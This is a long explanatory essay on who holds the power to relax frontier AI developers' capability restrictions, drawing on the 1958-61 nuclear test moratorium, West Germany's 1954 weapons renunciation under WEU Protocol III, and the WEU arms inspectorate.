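# Who may relax limits on frontier AI: outside control over changes to developers' capability restrictions

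## What a limit on AI capability is, and who can lift it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, promising to hold a system back or guard it more closely once it can do certain dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Such a limit, called a capability restriction, forbids a developer from training, using or releasing a system above some level of ability, either outright or until a stated safeguard is in place.

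Somebody can usually loosen a limit, and the question of who should be able to is older than AI. States have given up weapons under rules that gave outsiders a say in any later loosening of those limits, as West Germany did in 1954. AI developers have mostly written their own limits and kept the right to change them.

### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction on training stops a developer from making a system more capable. The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to develop a model further only if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out models that scored "critical". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, quotes the rule in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such frameworks.

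A restriction on internal use means that a company's own staff may not yet put an existing model to work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Until a model passes the first review, researchers may test it in a sealed environment, but employees may not use it for practical work.

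A release restriction keeps a model from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards.

A required safeguard is a condition the developer must meet to go ahead. For models above a certain level of danger, the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework required the company to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them.

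All four bind the developer. Rules about what customers may do with a model, such as a ban on asking a chatbot for weapons advice, bind the customer and leave the capability in place. The two kinds of rule can overlap, because a required safeguard may consist of training the model to refuse such requests. But users have found patterns of dialogue that get past refusals, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the refusal training altogether. A developer could relax a capability restriction without changing any customer rule, for instance by training a much stronger model than its framework used to allow.

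### The if-then form

Most safety frameworks state their limits conditionally. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out this form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. He adds that this probably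 means pausing development once warning signs appear, since a company can hardly avoid storing a model it has just trained.

Deciding whether the "if" has come true takes a good deal of judgement. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology, because a model that fails the easy task would surely fail the hard one. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model could do the hard task, so some frameworks bring in the safeguards when a model gets near the threshold.

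Because applying an if-then limit takes judgement, a developer can relax it in two ways. It can amend the text to raise the threshold or weaken the safeguard, or it can interpret the same text more leniently than before, finding that a model is still below the threshold or that weaker protections are good enough. Going ahead because the promised safeguards are actually in place does not relax the limit. The room for lenient interpretation depends on how the limit is written. Karnofsky noted that OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels of capability, whereas Google DeepMind's 2024 framework let the company choose safeguards case by case.

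Amendment is the easier route to spot. A provision for updating the policy was the only element that METR found in all twelve frameworks it compared in March 2025. Nine of them had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting release, and seven had conditions for halting development.

### Setting, checking and relaxing

The power to set a limit, the power to check that the developer follows it, and the power to relax it are easy to confuse. A company can share the first two widely and keep the power to relax the limit entirely to itself.

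The commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 give outsiders some part in setting limits but do not require outsiders to agree to changes. In the text as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to defining their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also commit to explaining what part outsiders play, "if at all", in checking whether each company adheres to its framework. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they will publish the new approach and their reasons. This freedom to revise also covers their promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds.

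Several kinds of person or body could hold the power to relax:

- **Executives** hold it unless someone arranges otherwise, since they run the company that wrote the limit.
- **A board of directors**, or one of its committees, can reserve the decision to itself. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group may review judgements about whether a model's protections suffice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.
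- **A trust** that stands apart from the shareholders could have to approve a change. Its independence turns on who appoints the trustees and who can remove them.
- **An auditor** could have to certify that the grounds for a change are sound. Auditors normally check compliance and have no vote on the rule itself, and the company they audit usually pays them.
- **A regulator** could refuse permission under a statute or a licence.
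- **A court** could decide whether a change is lawful, if the limit sits in a law, a contract or an earlier court order.
- **An international body** could hold the decision for several countries at once.

Executives and directors belong to the restricted party, while a regulator, a court or an international body is fully an outside authority. A trust or an auditor may be one, depending on its terms. In August 2026, the power to change OpenAI's limits lay inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came near the critical level for cyberattack, where the framework's rules would constrain the model. The revision came with costly new monitoring, so it did not obviously loosen the limits.

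### Why a promise its maker can revoke is weak

Others act on a promise of restraint. A rival may slow down, or a government may put off a law. They need the promise to hold when the promiser most wants to drop it. If the promiser can withdraw it alone, it is mainly a statement of what the promiser currently wants, and anyone relying on it has to prepare for that to change. In the best-known case in AI, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short, then dropped the pledge in February 2026. The nuclear powers had learned something similar in 1961.

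The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 was a set of parallel promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, without a treaty. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how it began. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests. That summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He proposed that a later agreement continue the suspension year by year, as long as inspection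 was found each year to be working and disarmament talks to be making progress, but he did not say who would decide whether these conditions were met.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, the day the talks opened, but the Soviet Union continued for a little longer. On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation. The American suspension was now voluntary, and he said it would continue "for the time being".

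In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear testing to 31 December, as Time magazine reported. According to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, the Soviet government replied that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did, and only then would it be "free of this pledge". The American promise would therefore expire on a set date unless someone renewed it, while the Soviet one would last until the Western powers resumed testing. Eisenhower let the American promise expire. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December 1959, said that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance.

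Neither side tested for another twenty months, though soldiers and weapons scientists pressed both governments to start again. At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union was resuming tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Soviet tests began on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and American testing restarted in the middle of the month. Burr and Montford report that the two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

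The Soviet pledge of 1959 looked the firmer of the two because it had no expiry date and named the only event that would end it. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested since, but France had. No one outside Moscow had the standing to decide whether a French test counted as a Western resumption. A conditional promise is worth little more than an unconditional one if its maker also decides whether the condition has been met.

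Kennedy drew a different lesson, that a moratorium needs inspection. In his address of 2 March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), he said that the Soviet Union had spent many months secretly preparing its series of more than 40 tests, and that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He was justifying his own return to atmospheric testing and had every reason to stress Soviet deceit. His point about preparations is still a good one, because inspectors might have given months of warning, whereas the broadcast gave about a day. But the resumption itself was public, and better detection would not have given anyone a say over it. A formal right of consent probably would not have stopped a superpower in the middle of the Berlin crisis, but it would have made the resumption a breach of an agreed procedure and might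 have forced some delay.

The moratorium held for almost three years, with no American promise in force for much of that time. Revocable restraint can last while each side prefers it to the alternative, but nobody relying on it can tell when that preference is about to change.

### The opposite worry

A limit that nobody can change has its own dangers. In his address, Kennedy argued that if the United States stood still while the Soviet Union moved ahead, the West's ability to deter or survive an all-out attack would be seriously weakened. He also thought that a country that held back from testing would lose good scientists as well as the tests themselves, because they would not wait around for an experiment that might never take place. An AI developer bound by a permanent limit could make much the same argument about a rival that had accepted none.

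The limit may also be badly set. METR observes that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, and the tests developers use to measure their models against a limit are still new. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, proposes to base thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A permanent limit based on perplexity could therefore block a harmless model and allow a dangerous one that reasons well. The public would also lose any medicines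 or cyber defences that the harmless model might have helped to produce.

OpenAI's answer is that the limits should move, which seems a reasonable reply to the worry about frozen limits. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that they "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, and that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The proposal leaves open who would decide that confidence has grown enough, and InfoCom notes that it also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Creating an outside authority would not by itself settle the matter, because an official who will be blamed for an accident but not for a missed benefit may refuse changes that ought to go through.

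So a limit needs a revision rule, which specifies who must agree to a change and on what grounds. Four questions clarify what any such rule means in practice.

1. **Who must ask for the change?** Under some rules the restricted party has to apply to somebody and give its reasons beforehand. Under the Seoul commitments a company changes its approach and explains itself in a public update.
2. **Who establishes the facts?** A request to relax a limit rests on claims about what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. An authority that had to rely on such figures would be deciding on the applicant's word.
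3. **Who decides?** The answer may be one of the seven holders listed above, or several acting together, and it matters whether the restricted party can appoint, pay or dismiss them.
4. **What is the default?** If nobody decides anything, the limit either stays or lapses. Eisenhower's suspension lapsed, so anyone who wanted to keep it had to win a fresh decision each time. Where a limit stays by default, the party that wants to be free of it has to do the persuading, and delay works against that party.

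## West Germany's 1954 weapons renunciation and the rule for changing it

In October 1954 West Germany promised not to make certain weapons. Unlike Eisenhower's suspension of nuclear tests, the promise had no end date. The treaty that recorded it contained no procedure for releasing West Germany from the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. It allowed changes to the limits on guided missiles, naval mines, large warships and strategic bombers only if NATO's commander in Europe and a council of seven states agreed. By 1984 the council had lifted all of those limits.

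### Why Adenauer made the promise

In 1954 West Germany was an occupied country without an army. The United States, Britain and France wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union, but they also wanted to keep control over which weapons a rearmed Germany could build. Their first plan was the European Defence Community, a joint army whose treaty restricted German arms production. The French National Assembly rejected that treaty in August 1954.

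Nine governments met in London at the end of September to find a substitute. They agreed that West Germany would join NATO, and that West Germany and Italy would join the Brussels Treaty, a defence pact that Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had signed in 1948. On 2 October a dispute with the French over how to restrict German arms nearly broke up the talks. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, ended the dispute by declaring that his country would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and would make certain other arms only with its allies' permission.

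Adenauer got a great deal in return. According to Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the three Western powers ended the occupation and recognised West German sovereignty, though they kept their rights over Berlin and could station troops in the country even against its will. They also recognised Adenauer's government as the only legitimate one in Germany and renewed their security guarantees, and Britain undertook to keep its forces on the continent.

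Adenauer gave up little that was of use to him at the time. Geppert and Löttel (2025), in *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen*, quote his report to party leaders on 11 October, in which he said that a hydrogen bomb cost 10 million dollars and that West Germany was obviously in no position to build one. He had already accepted a similar renunciation in the failed defence treaty. He added that Belgium and the Netherlands had now joined him in the new renunciation, so there was not even a "shadow" of discrimination against Germany.

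On 25 October 1954, an MP asked Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, what representations had led to Adenauer's declaration. Eden answered "None" and called the declaration "a voluntary act by the German Chancellor", according to Hansard (1954), the record of the British Parliament.

The diplomatic papers that Lahti cites make this hard to accept. On 14 September the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told Eden that the allies could not impose restrictions, but that "a voluntary and public declaration of self-imposed limitations" was possible. American and British officials prepared such a pledge, and Adenauer accepted the idea in principle. On 1 October Dulles suggested to Adenauer that West Germany give up making the weapons on the old treaty's list. Adenauer made his declaration the next day, and Dulles told his colleagues in Washington that the chancellor had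 saved the talks with "a highly statesmanlike proposal".

Eden's "None" was misleading at best. "Voluntary" is easier to defend, because Adenauer could have refused, and he bargained successfully for more freedom in civilian nuclear work. But refusing would have put NATO membership and the end of the occupation at risk. The other governments had given something in exchange for the promise, so they had a fair claim to a say before West Germany changed or withdrew it.

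### Protocol III and its two lists

The governments signed the new agreements in Paris on 23 October 1954. The agreements came into force on 6 May 1955 and turned the old pact into the Western European Union (WEU), with a Council of its member states, according to CVCE's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954). One of the agreements, Protocol III, dealt with armaments, and its text is in German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954).

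In Article 1, the seven members "take note of and record their agreement with" Adenauer's declaration, which the protocol dates to 3 October. This turned a statement the chancellor had made at a conference into an obligation to six other states. Lahti concludes that only an explicit release by the states to which the declaration was made could end West Germany's obligation. West Germany also agreed to let a WEU agency inspect its compliance.

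Annex II defines the weapons for which the protocol provides no way to lift the ban. An atomic weapon, for example, is one that contains, or is designed to contain, nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and that can cause mass destruction, injury or poisoning. Parts especially designed for such a weapon, or primarily useful in one, also count. Materials and equipment for civilian purposes or research are exempt, and the ban covers only factories "earmarked solely" for making the weapons. The failed defence treaty had covered factories earmarked "primarily" for them, so the new wording exempted plants with a genuine civilian use.

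Britain in particular still wanted some limit on German nuclear work, so Adenauer promised separately that for two years West Germany would build only reactors of up to 10 megawatts and would keep its stocks of nuclear material small. He kept this promise out of the treaty and free of inspection. Lahti notes that he gave up nothing by making it, since West Germany had neither the plans nor the means to exceed the limits in that time.

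Nobody could lift the ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons under Protocol III, but the Council could change its scope. Article 1 required the Council to define the weapons more closely and keep the definitions up to date, without stating what majority it needed. An update could extend the ban to a newly invented weapon or exempt a weapon by narrowing a definition, much as an AI developer can relax a threshold by interpreting it more leniently.

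Annex III lists the weapons that the Council could release:

- **Guided and long-range missiles.** The definition took in any missile whose speed or direction someone could influence after launch. It exempted small anti-aircraft missiles, up to 2 metres long and with a range of up to 32 kilometres.
- **Influence mines.** These are naval mines that outside influences alone can set off.
- **Warships.** West Germany could not build warships of more than 3,000 tons, submarines of more than 350 tons, or warships with any engine other than steam, diesel, petrol, gas turbine or jet, which ruled out nuclear propulsion.
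- **Bombers for strategic purposes.**

### The three consents

Under Article 2, a weapon stayed on this list unless three parties agreed to remove it. NATO's Supreme Commander had to recommend the change "in accordance with the needs of the armed forces", and the West German government had to ask for it. The WEU Council then had to approve it by a two-thirds majority.

Each of the seven members had one vote, so a two-thirds majority required five votes and any three opponents could block a resolution. France, whose fears had done the most to shape the arrangement, needed two allies to stop a relaxation.

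Article 2 did not bar West Germany from voting on its own request, but this did not change the number of allies it had to persuade. If it voted in favour, it needed the support of four of the other six members, the same number it would have needed if the rule had excluded it and required two thirds of those six. Its vote also does not seem to have decided anything in practice. In Hansard (1962), the minister Edward Heath told Parliament that all five amendments until then had unanimous support. The Council was unanimous again in 1963 and 1980. West Germany sat on the Council and presumably voted for its own requests, though the ministers' answers to Parliament do not list the votes.

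Lahti writes that when the allies discussed who should verify the German promise, the French and British governments thought NATO unsuited to the job because it aimed to maximise allied forces. Yet they gave NATO's commander, an American general, the power to start or stop any relaxation, based only on whether the alliance had a military need for the weapon. The Council members had to judge whether West Germany could safely have it, and Article 2 gave them no criteria for deciding.

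### What the Council released

Most of the dates are in the British parliamentary record, because MPs followed the subject closely. Hansard (1961) lists the relaxations up to May of that year, and the submarine changes appear in the 1962 answer and in Hansard (1963). In Hansard (1980) another minister, Sir Ian Gilmour, said that the Council had amended the warship paragraph five times between 1958 and 1973. Four of those amendments have known dates between 1958 and 1963, so the fifth dates from 1973. The source for the final decision, made in 1984, is Berrier (1986), *Rapport d'information*, a report to the French Senate.

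| Date of Council decision | What West Germany could now make |
|---|---|
| 9 May 1958 | Guided anti-tank missiles |
| 16 October 1958 | One training ship of 4,800 to 5,000 tons |
| 21 October 1959 | Surface-to-air and air-to-air guided missiles for anti-aircraft defence, without the old limits on size and range |
| 24 May 1961 | Influence mines; eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons with tactical missiles for sea combat; naval auxiliaries of up to 6,000 tons |
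| 19 October 1962 | Submarines of up to 450 tons, instead of 350 |
| 9 October 1963 | Six submarines of up to 1,000 tons |
| 1973 | Fifth amendment to the warship paragraph |
| 21 July 1980 | Warships of any kind, as the Council cancelled the whole paragraph |
| 27 June 1984 | All remaining conventional weapons on the list |

No refusal appears in these answers. According to Hansard (1959), West Germany had made three requests by December of that year, and the Council had granted all three. This is only weak evidence that the allies would have agreed to anything, because the Council could not vote on a request without the commander's support. He could turn one down informally before it reached the Council.

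There is some sign of delay over the larger submarines. In January 1963 a British diplomat was already asking whether the WEU Council in London or NATO's council in Paris was responsible for changes to German submarine tonnage, according to the description accompanying Fielding (1963), *Letter from Leslie Fielding to the UK delegation to NATO*. In July, according to Hansard, Heath told MPs that Britain supported a proposal for submarines above 450 tons, which the WEU Council had considered but not yet acted on. The Council adopted the change on 9 October.

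The relaxations were often narrow. The Council allowed one training ship, eight destroyers and six larger submarines, but kept the general limits in place. In the amended text printed in Tractatenblad (1965), the Dutch treaty series, combat vessels over 3,000 tons remain forbidden "with the exception of" the destroyers and the training ship. If West Germany wanted a seventh large submarine, it had to return to the Council. Ministers did not tell Parliament whether West Germany had originally asked for more than the Council allowed.

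West Germany could also use a quota to supply another country's navy. By 1971 it had decided to supply four submarines to Greece and count them against the six it had gained in 1963. When an MP asked why Britain had not objected, the reply was that the Council had not needed to act and had simply taken note (Hansard, 1971). The three consents governed whether West Germany could build the boats, and the Council did not vote again on who would get them.

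Officials justified relaxing the limits by saying that they had to keep up with NATO's plans and with weapon design. Defending the May 1961 decision in Hansard (1961), Heath said that the restrictions on conventional weapons were "not immutable" and that the 1954 agreements had allowed for the need to revise them. He added that West Germany had committed all its operational warships to NATO.

By 1984 the argument for relaxing the limits had shifted to equality among members, a ground that Article 2 did not mention. That June, Jean-Marie Caro, president of the WEU's parliamentary assembly, called for members to drop outdated parts of the treaty so that all of them would be fully equal. Berrier explains that he meant the last bans on German conventional weapons, which the Council lifted the same month. After thirty years as an ally, West Germany no longer seemed to need special limits on its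 conventional arms, and the case for relaxing them had little to do with any particular weapon.

Every change went in West Germany's favour, as one would expect from a procedure designed for releasing weapons and from allies who increasingly trusted the country. The record shows that a revision rule requiring outside consent can adjust limits over decades without any party withdrawing. The Council never faced a West German government determined to get a weapon its allies opposed, so it is unclear whether the rule could have held in that case.

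### Weapons made somewhere else

The promise covered only manufacture on West German territory. West Germany could still make weapons abroad, import them, keep them at home, and do research that stopped short of production. Lahti calls the promise "no definitive 'no'" to nuclear weapons.

People often described the protocol as broader than its text. German History in Documents and Images introduces it as a renunciation of developing, producing and using atomic weapons. Adenauer told the Bundestag, the West German parliament, in 1954 that his government had given up using them. In background talks with journalists in 1957, however, he said that West Germany could not make atomic weapons for the moment but could certainly use them.

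Historians disagree about why the promise was so narrow. Some have blamed hasty drafting, while Matthias Küntzel has hinted that the West Germans were looking for loopholes. Lahti finds it more convincing that the promise followed earlier demands. The Western powers had asked for a ban on manufacture in Germany since 1950, and Dulles's suggestion drew on those demands. Other ways of getting a bomb also looked unlikely in 1954, since American law forbade the export of nuclear weapons and France had not yet started making any. The United States also had a reason not to ask for more, because it wanted to keep the right to station nuclear weapons in West Germany.

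The promise did not cover the possession and use of nuclear weapons by German forces, and the allies disagreed about who could permit this. In autumn 1954 Eden argued publicly that NATO's council could do so by unanimous decision. By the following spring the French government held that only a unanimous WEU decision could. American officials avoided the subject in public until the treaties were safely ratified, then told the French that interpreting the WEU treaty was up to its member states.

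The gap began to matter as France moved towards a bomb. In October 1956 Adenauer told his cabinet that West Germany should use Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation then under negotiation, to get the ability to make nuclear weapons as quickly as possible. A few weeks after the Suez crisis that autumn, he told the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, that he disliked having a friend with nuclear weapons while having none himself. Mollet replied that in that case they would need their own within five years. Schwarz writes in his essay *Adenauer und die Kernwaffen* that the exchange helped start a short period of French-German nuclear cooperation, which the Americans knew about. The work began discreetly in 1957 and also involved Italy.

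West Germany could have helped the other two countries build a nuclear weapon in France without breaking the wording of its promise or needing anyone's consent under Article 2. Protocol III let the WEU Council decide by majority vote how many such weapons a member could hold on the European mainland, but that rule restricted the states still entitled to make them, such as France. Charles de Gaulle abruptly stopped the cooperation after he took office in June 1958. This change in French policy, rather than any part of the revision rule, kept West Germany from exploring this route further.

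### Whether the promise lapsed if circumstances changed

Adenauer later claimed that his promise had been conditional from the start. In memoirs published in 1966, he wrote that after the declaration Dulles came over and said, loudly enough for the whole room to hear, that it surely held only *rebus sic stantibus* ("as things stand"). Under this legal doctrine, a treaty obligation can lapse if the circumstances behind it fundamentally change. Adenauer recalled answering just as loudly that Dulles had understood him correctly, while everyone else stayed silent.

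Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, who was with him as interpreter and military adviser, remembered the conversation differently. He told Schwarz in 1989 that neither man had used the phrase on that occasion. In his version, Dulles thanked Adenauer and said he understood that the chancellor would be thinking about future developments. Adenauer told Kielmansegg to reply that he wanted his twelve divisions first, and then they could talk further. Dulles smiled and left the room.

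Little written evidence supports Adenauer's account. Geppert and Löttel report that the American record of the conference does not mention the remark, and that nobody has found it in British or French files. While preparing his memoirs, Adenauer asked two former aides about it. Herbert Blankenhorn could not remember it. Walter Hallstein confirmed its gist but doubted that all the delegates had heard and accepted it.

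The timing is suspicious too. Adenauer mentioned no such condition when he explained the agreement to the Bundestag on 5 October 1954, or to his party six days later. As far as the records show, he first invoked the doctrine in a cabinet meeting on 20 July 1956, after reports that Washington planned to cut conventional forces and rely more on nuclear weapons. According to Geppert and Löttel, he first connected it with Dulles in a conversation with de Gaulle in July 1960, after Dulles had died in May 1959. In 1961 he told West Germany's defence council that Dulles had made the remark to him privately, which doesn't fit the scene in his memoirs.

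Meanwhile, his remarks in cabinet had become bolder. According to an extract that the defence ministry copied from the minutes of 19 December 1956, he called for making nuclear weapons in West Germany, which the promise forbade. A month later the chancellor's office asked everyone who had received the minutes to replace that page, and the official version does not contain the statement. In February 1957 he told ministers that West Germany could revoke its renunciation at any time.

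Biographers disagree about whether Adenauer accepted the renunciation as permanent. Henning Köhler thinks that Adenauer gave up German nuclear weapons for good in 1954, under pressure, and that an experienced lawyer like Dulles could not have offered him such an escape. Schwarz argues that Adenauer never accepted non-nuclear status as permanent and kept the option open throughout. Geppert and Löttel doubt that the public scene took place but think that Dulles may have said something encouraging in private. They add that Adenauer probably expected West Germany's room for manoeuvre to grow. This reading seems the most likely because it explains why he made no fuss about a condition in 1954 and why he needed one later.

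Even so, Adenauer's private expectations could not determine what he had promised the other six states. Lahti notes that an international court had recognised the doctrine in 1932, although the State Department's lawyers still called it "highly controversial" thirty years later. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. An American withdrawal from Europe might have met that test. NATO's growing reliance on nuclear weapons, which prompted Adenauer's remark in 1956, was a weaker case because the United States had begun to stress battlefield nuclear weapons around 1953, before he made the promise.

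The design of Protocol III also counts against his view. The protocol required three consents for a larger training ship, so it would be odd if West Germany could decide for itself when it could build an atomic bomb. If West Germany alone judged whether circumstances had changed, its strictest promise would have been the easiest to escape, and no firmer than the Soviet test pledge of 1959.

Bonn still used Adenauer's claim as a bargaining tool, to remind Washington that German restraint depended on American protection. The American government tacitly went along with this. The link made the promise less secure on paper, but it also gave the United States a reason to keep its guarantee credible, so it may have done more to preserve the promise than to weaken it.

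### The 1990 renewal

Germany renewed its renunciation when it reunified. Rombach (2025), in *No, Germany is not getting the Bomb. Why should it?*, writes that the 1990 treaty on unification required Germany to renounce the pursuit and acquisition of all weapons of mass destruction. That wording closes the gap left in 1954, because a country that may not acquire a weapon can neither import one nor have one made abroad. Germany had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1990.

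The renewal changed which states Germany owed its promise to. In 1954 they were its new Western allies, who wanted a strong military partner. The parties to the 1990 treaty include Russia, which Rombach describes as Germany's main security threat. He warns that a breach could give Russia a pretext to reoccupy eastern Germany, even though the four wartime Allies gave up their remaining rights over Germany when it reunified.

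## How inspectors checked West Germany's promise

Adenauer also accepted supervision in his 1954 declaration. The Council of the Western European Union, which voted on relaxations, had its own inspectors at the Agency for the Control of Armaments in Paris to check whether West Germany was keeping its promise. They looked at German production of warships, missiles and aircraft and reported nothing forbidden. But they had no means of checking for atomic weapons, the most dangerous item in the promise.

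### Mandate and staff

Protocol IV, one of the 1954 agreements printed in NATO's *Documents relating to the revision and extension of the Brussels Treaty*, required the Agency to check that West Germany was not making the weapons it had renounced. The Agency also had to control the stocks of major weapons that each member held on the European mainland, including tanks, guided missiles, submarines, military aircraft and guns of more than 90 mm calibre.

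Because of the second task, the Agency inspected other countries as well as West Germany. The historian Jenny Raflik writes in *Arms control* that the main aim was to reassure the French about German rearmament, but that all the members accepted the Agency's authority to avoid discriminating against one of them.

The Agency had only about 20 experts in defence and weapons technology. Its director served a single five-year term, so he did not depend on governments for reappointment. But the Council had to appoint him unanimously, which let any member, including West Germany, veto a candidate.

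The protocol limited what this staff could inspect. The Agency could work only on the European mainland. According to Raflik, Britain obtained this condition in exchange for stationing large forces there. NATO authorities inspected the forces and depots under NATO command. Elsewhere on the mainland, the Agency's inspectors were to examine finished weapons and listed components but not production processes, much as an outside evaluator might test an AI developer's finished model without seeing how it was trained.

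If inspectors found a forbidden weapon in production, the Agency had to tell the Council at once. The Council could leave a minor breach for the member to correct. If the breach was serious, the Council would ask the member for an explanation and, if that was unsatisfactory, take whatever measures it thought necessary, under a procedure to be decided later. It made these decisions by majority vote, so four of the seven states could act on a breach, while relaxing a limit took five.

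### One year of checks

Each year began with a questionnaire on land, air and naval forces. A government stated how many weapons of each type its forces needed, how many they had at the start of the year, and how it planned to get the rest, by making or buying them or receiving them as aid. It also gave details of its exports and defence budget.

The Agency then compared these answers with NATO's annual review of its members' forces and with figures from the United States and Canada on the military aid they were sending. If a government left a delivery of American tanks off its form, the Agency could find the omission by checking the American figures. For units under NATO command, the declared total had to be consistent with the needs NATO recognised. The Agency reported the resulting figures to the Council as the appropriate levels for that year, so the limit on stocks changed with NATO's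 plans.

For police and other forces under national command, the Agency had to accept whatever number the member declared. An agreement signed in December 1957 would have set limits for police and internal defence forces, but West Germany and Luxembourg had not approved it two years later, according to a note from the Secretary-General of WEU (1959).

Finally, groups of three experts visited military units, depots and factories. The Council adopted rules for these visits in May 1956, and the Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, published them in *Protocol tot wijziging en aanvulling* (1960). The director chose the site and normally gave the country's government at least five working days' notice, naming the inspectors, the date and the purpose. The government could send its officials along. It could also warn the depot or factory, unless the director asked it not to.

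On arrival, the inspectors handed the person in charge a copy of their written order. They could question managers, enter stores and offices, read the accounts, and take extracts. In a factory they could check listed weapons and components as workers assembled them, but they had to stay out of the rest of the plant.

In the summer of 1957 inspectors visited a tank depot at Gien and an aircraft depot at Limoges, both in France, with an officer from SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's Supreme Commander in Europe. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a collection of archive documents with summaries, describes their report. They found that the French questionnaire differed considerably from the depots' own records, as inspectors had already found at Bourges. Their remedy was a simpler questionnaire, sent out earlier in the year.

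### The convention that never came into force

Protocol IV called for tests at irregular intervals rather than routine inspections, with "free access on demand" to plants and depots. *Control of Arms*, an October 1954 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, described the coming inspections as "snap checks".

The 1956 rules removed much of the surprise from inspections, because a government always knew about them in advance. Protocol IV also required due process of law to protect private interests. Until the members agreed on how to provide it, inspectors needed the consent of both the government and the firm to enter a factory. Vice-Admiral John Hughes Hallett, a British MP who reported on the Agency for the WEU's parliamentary assembly, said in Hansard (1959) that asking for consent meant giving notice, which conflicted directly with the treaty's demand for irregular tests.

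On 14 December 1957, the seven governments had signed a convention to solve this problem. Under the text published by WEU (1957), a firm could seek compensation from a tribunal of three independent judges if inspectors abused their powers, and could demand the return of documents they had wrongly taken. The Agency could ask the tribunal's president for an order if anyone opposed an inspection or seemed likely to. If the president issued one, the national authorities had to get the inspectors in, and no national court could stop the inspection.

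The convention needed ratification by all seven members. The dates below come from the entry for the *Convention concerning measures to be taken by member States* (1957) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

| Member | Ratified the convention |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 July 1960 |
| West Germany | 10 July 1961 |
| Belgium | 16 April 1962 |
| Netherlands | 10 February 1963 |
| Luxembourg | 13 November 1963 |
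| Italy | 24 September 1966 |
| France | Never |

The British record, UK Parliament's *Convention concerning the Agency for the Control of Armaments* (1957), dates Italy's ratification four days earlier and leaves the date of entry into force blank. Britain might have ratified sooner if an MP had not found a grammatical error in the preliminary paperwork in December 1959. Hansard (1962) records that Edward Heath saw no need to ask France, Italy and the Netherlands when they would ratify.

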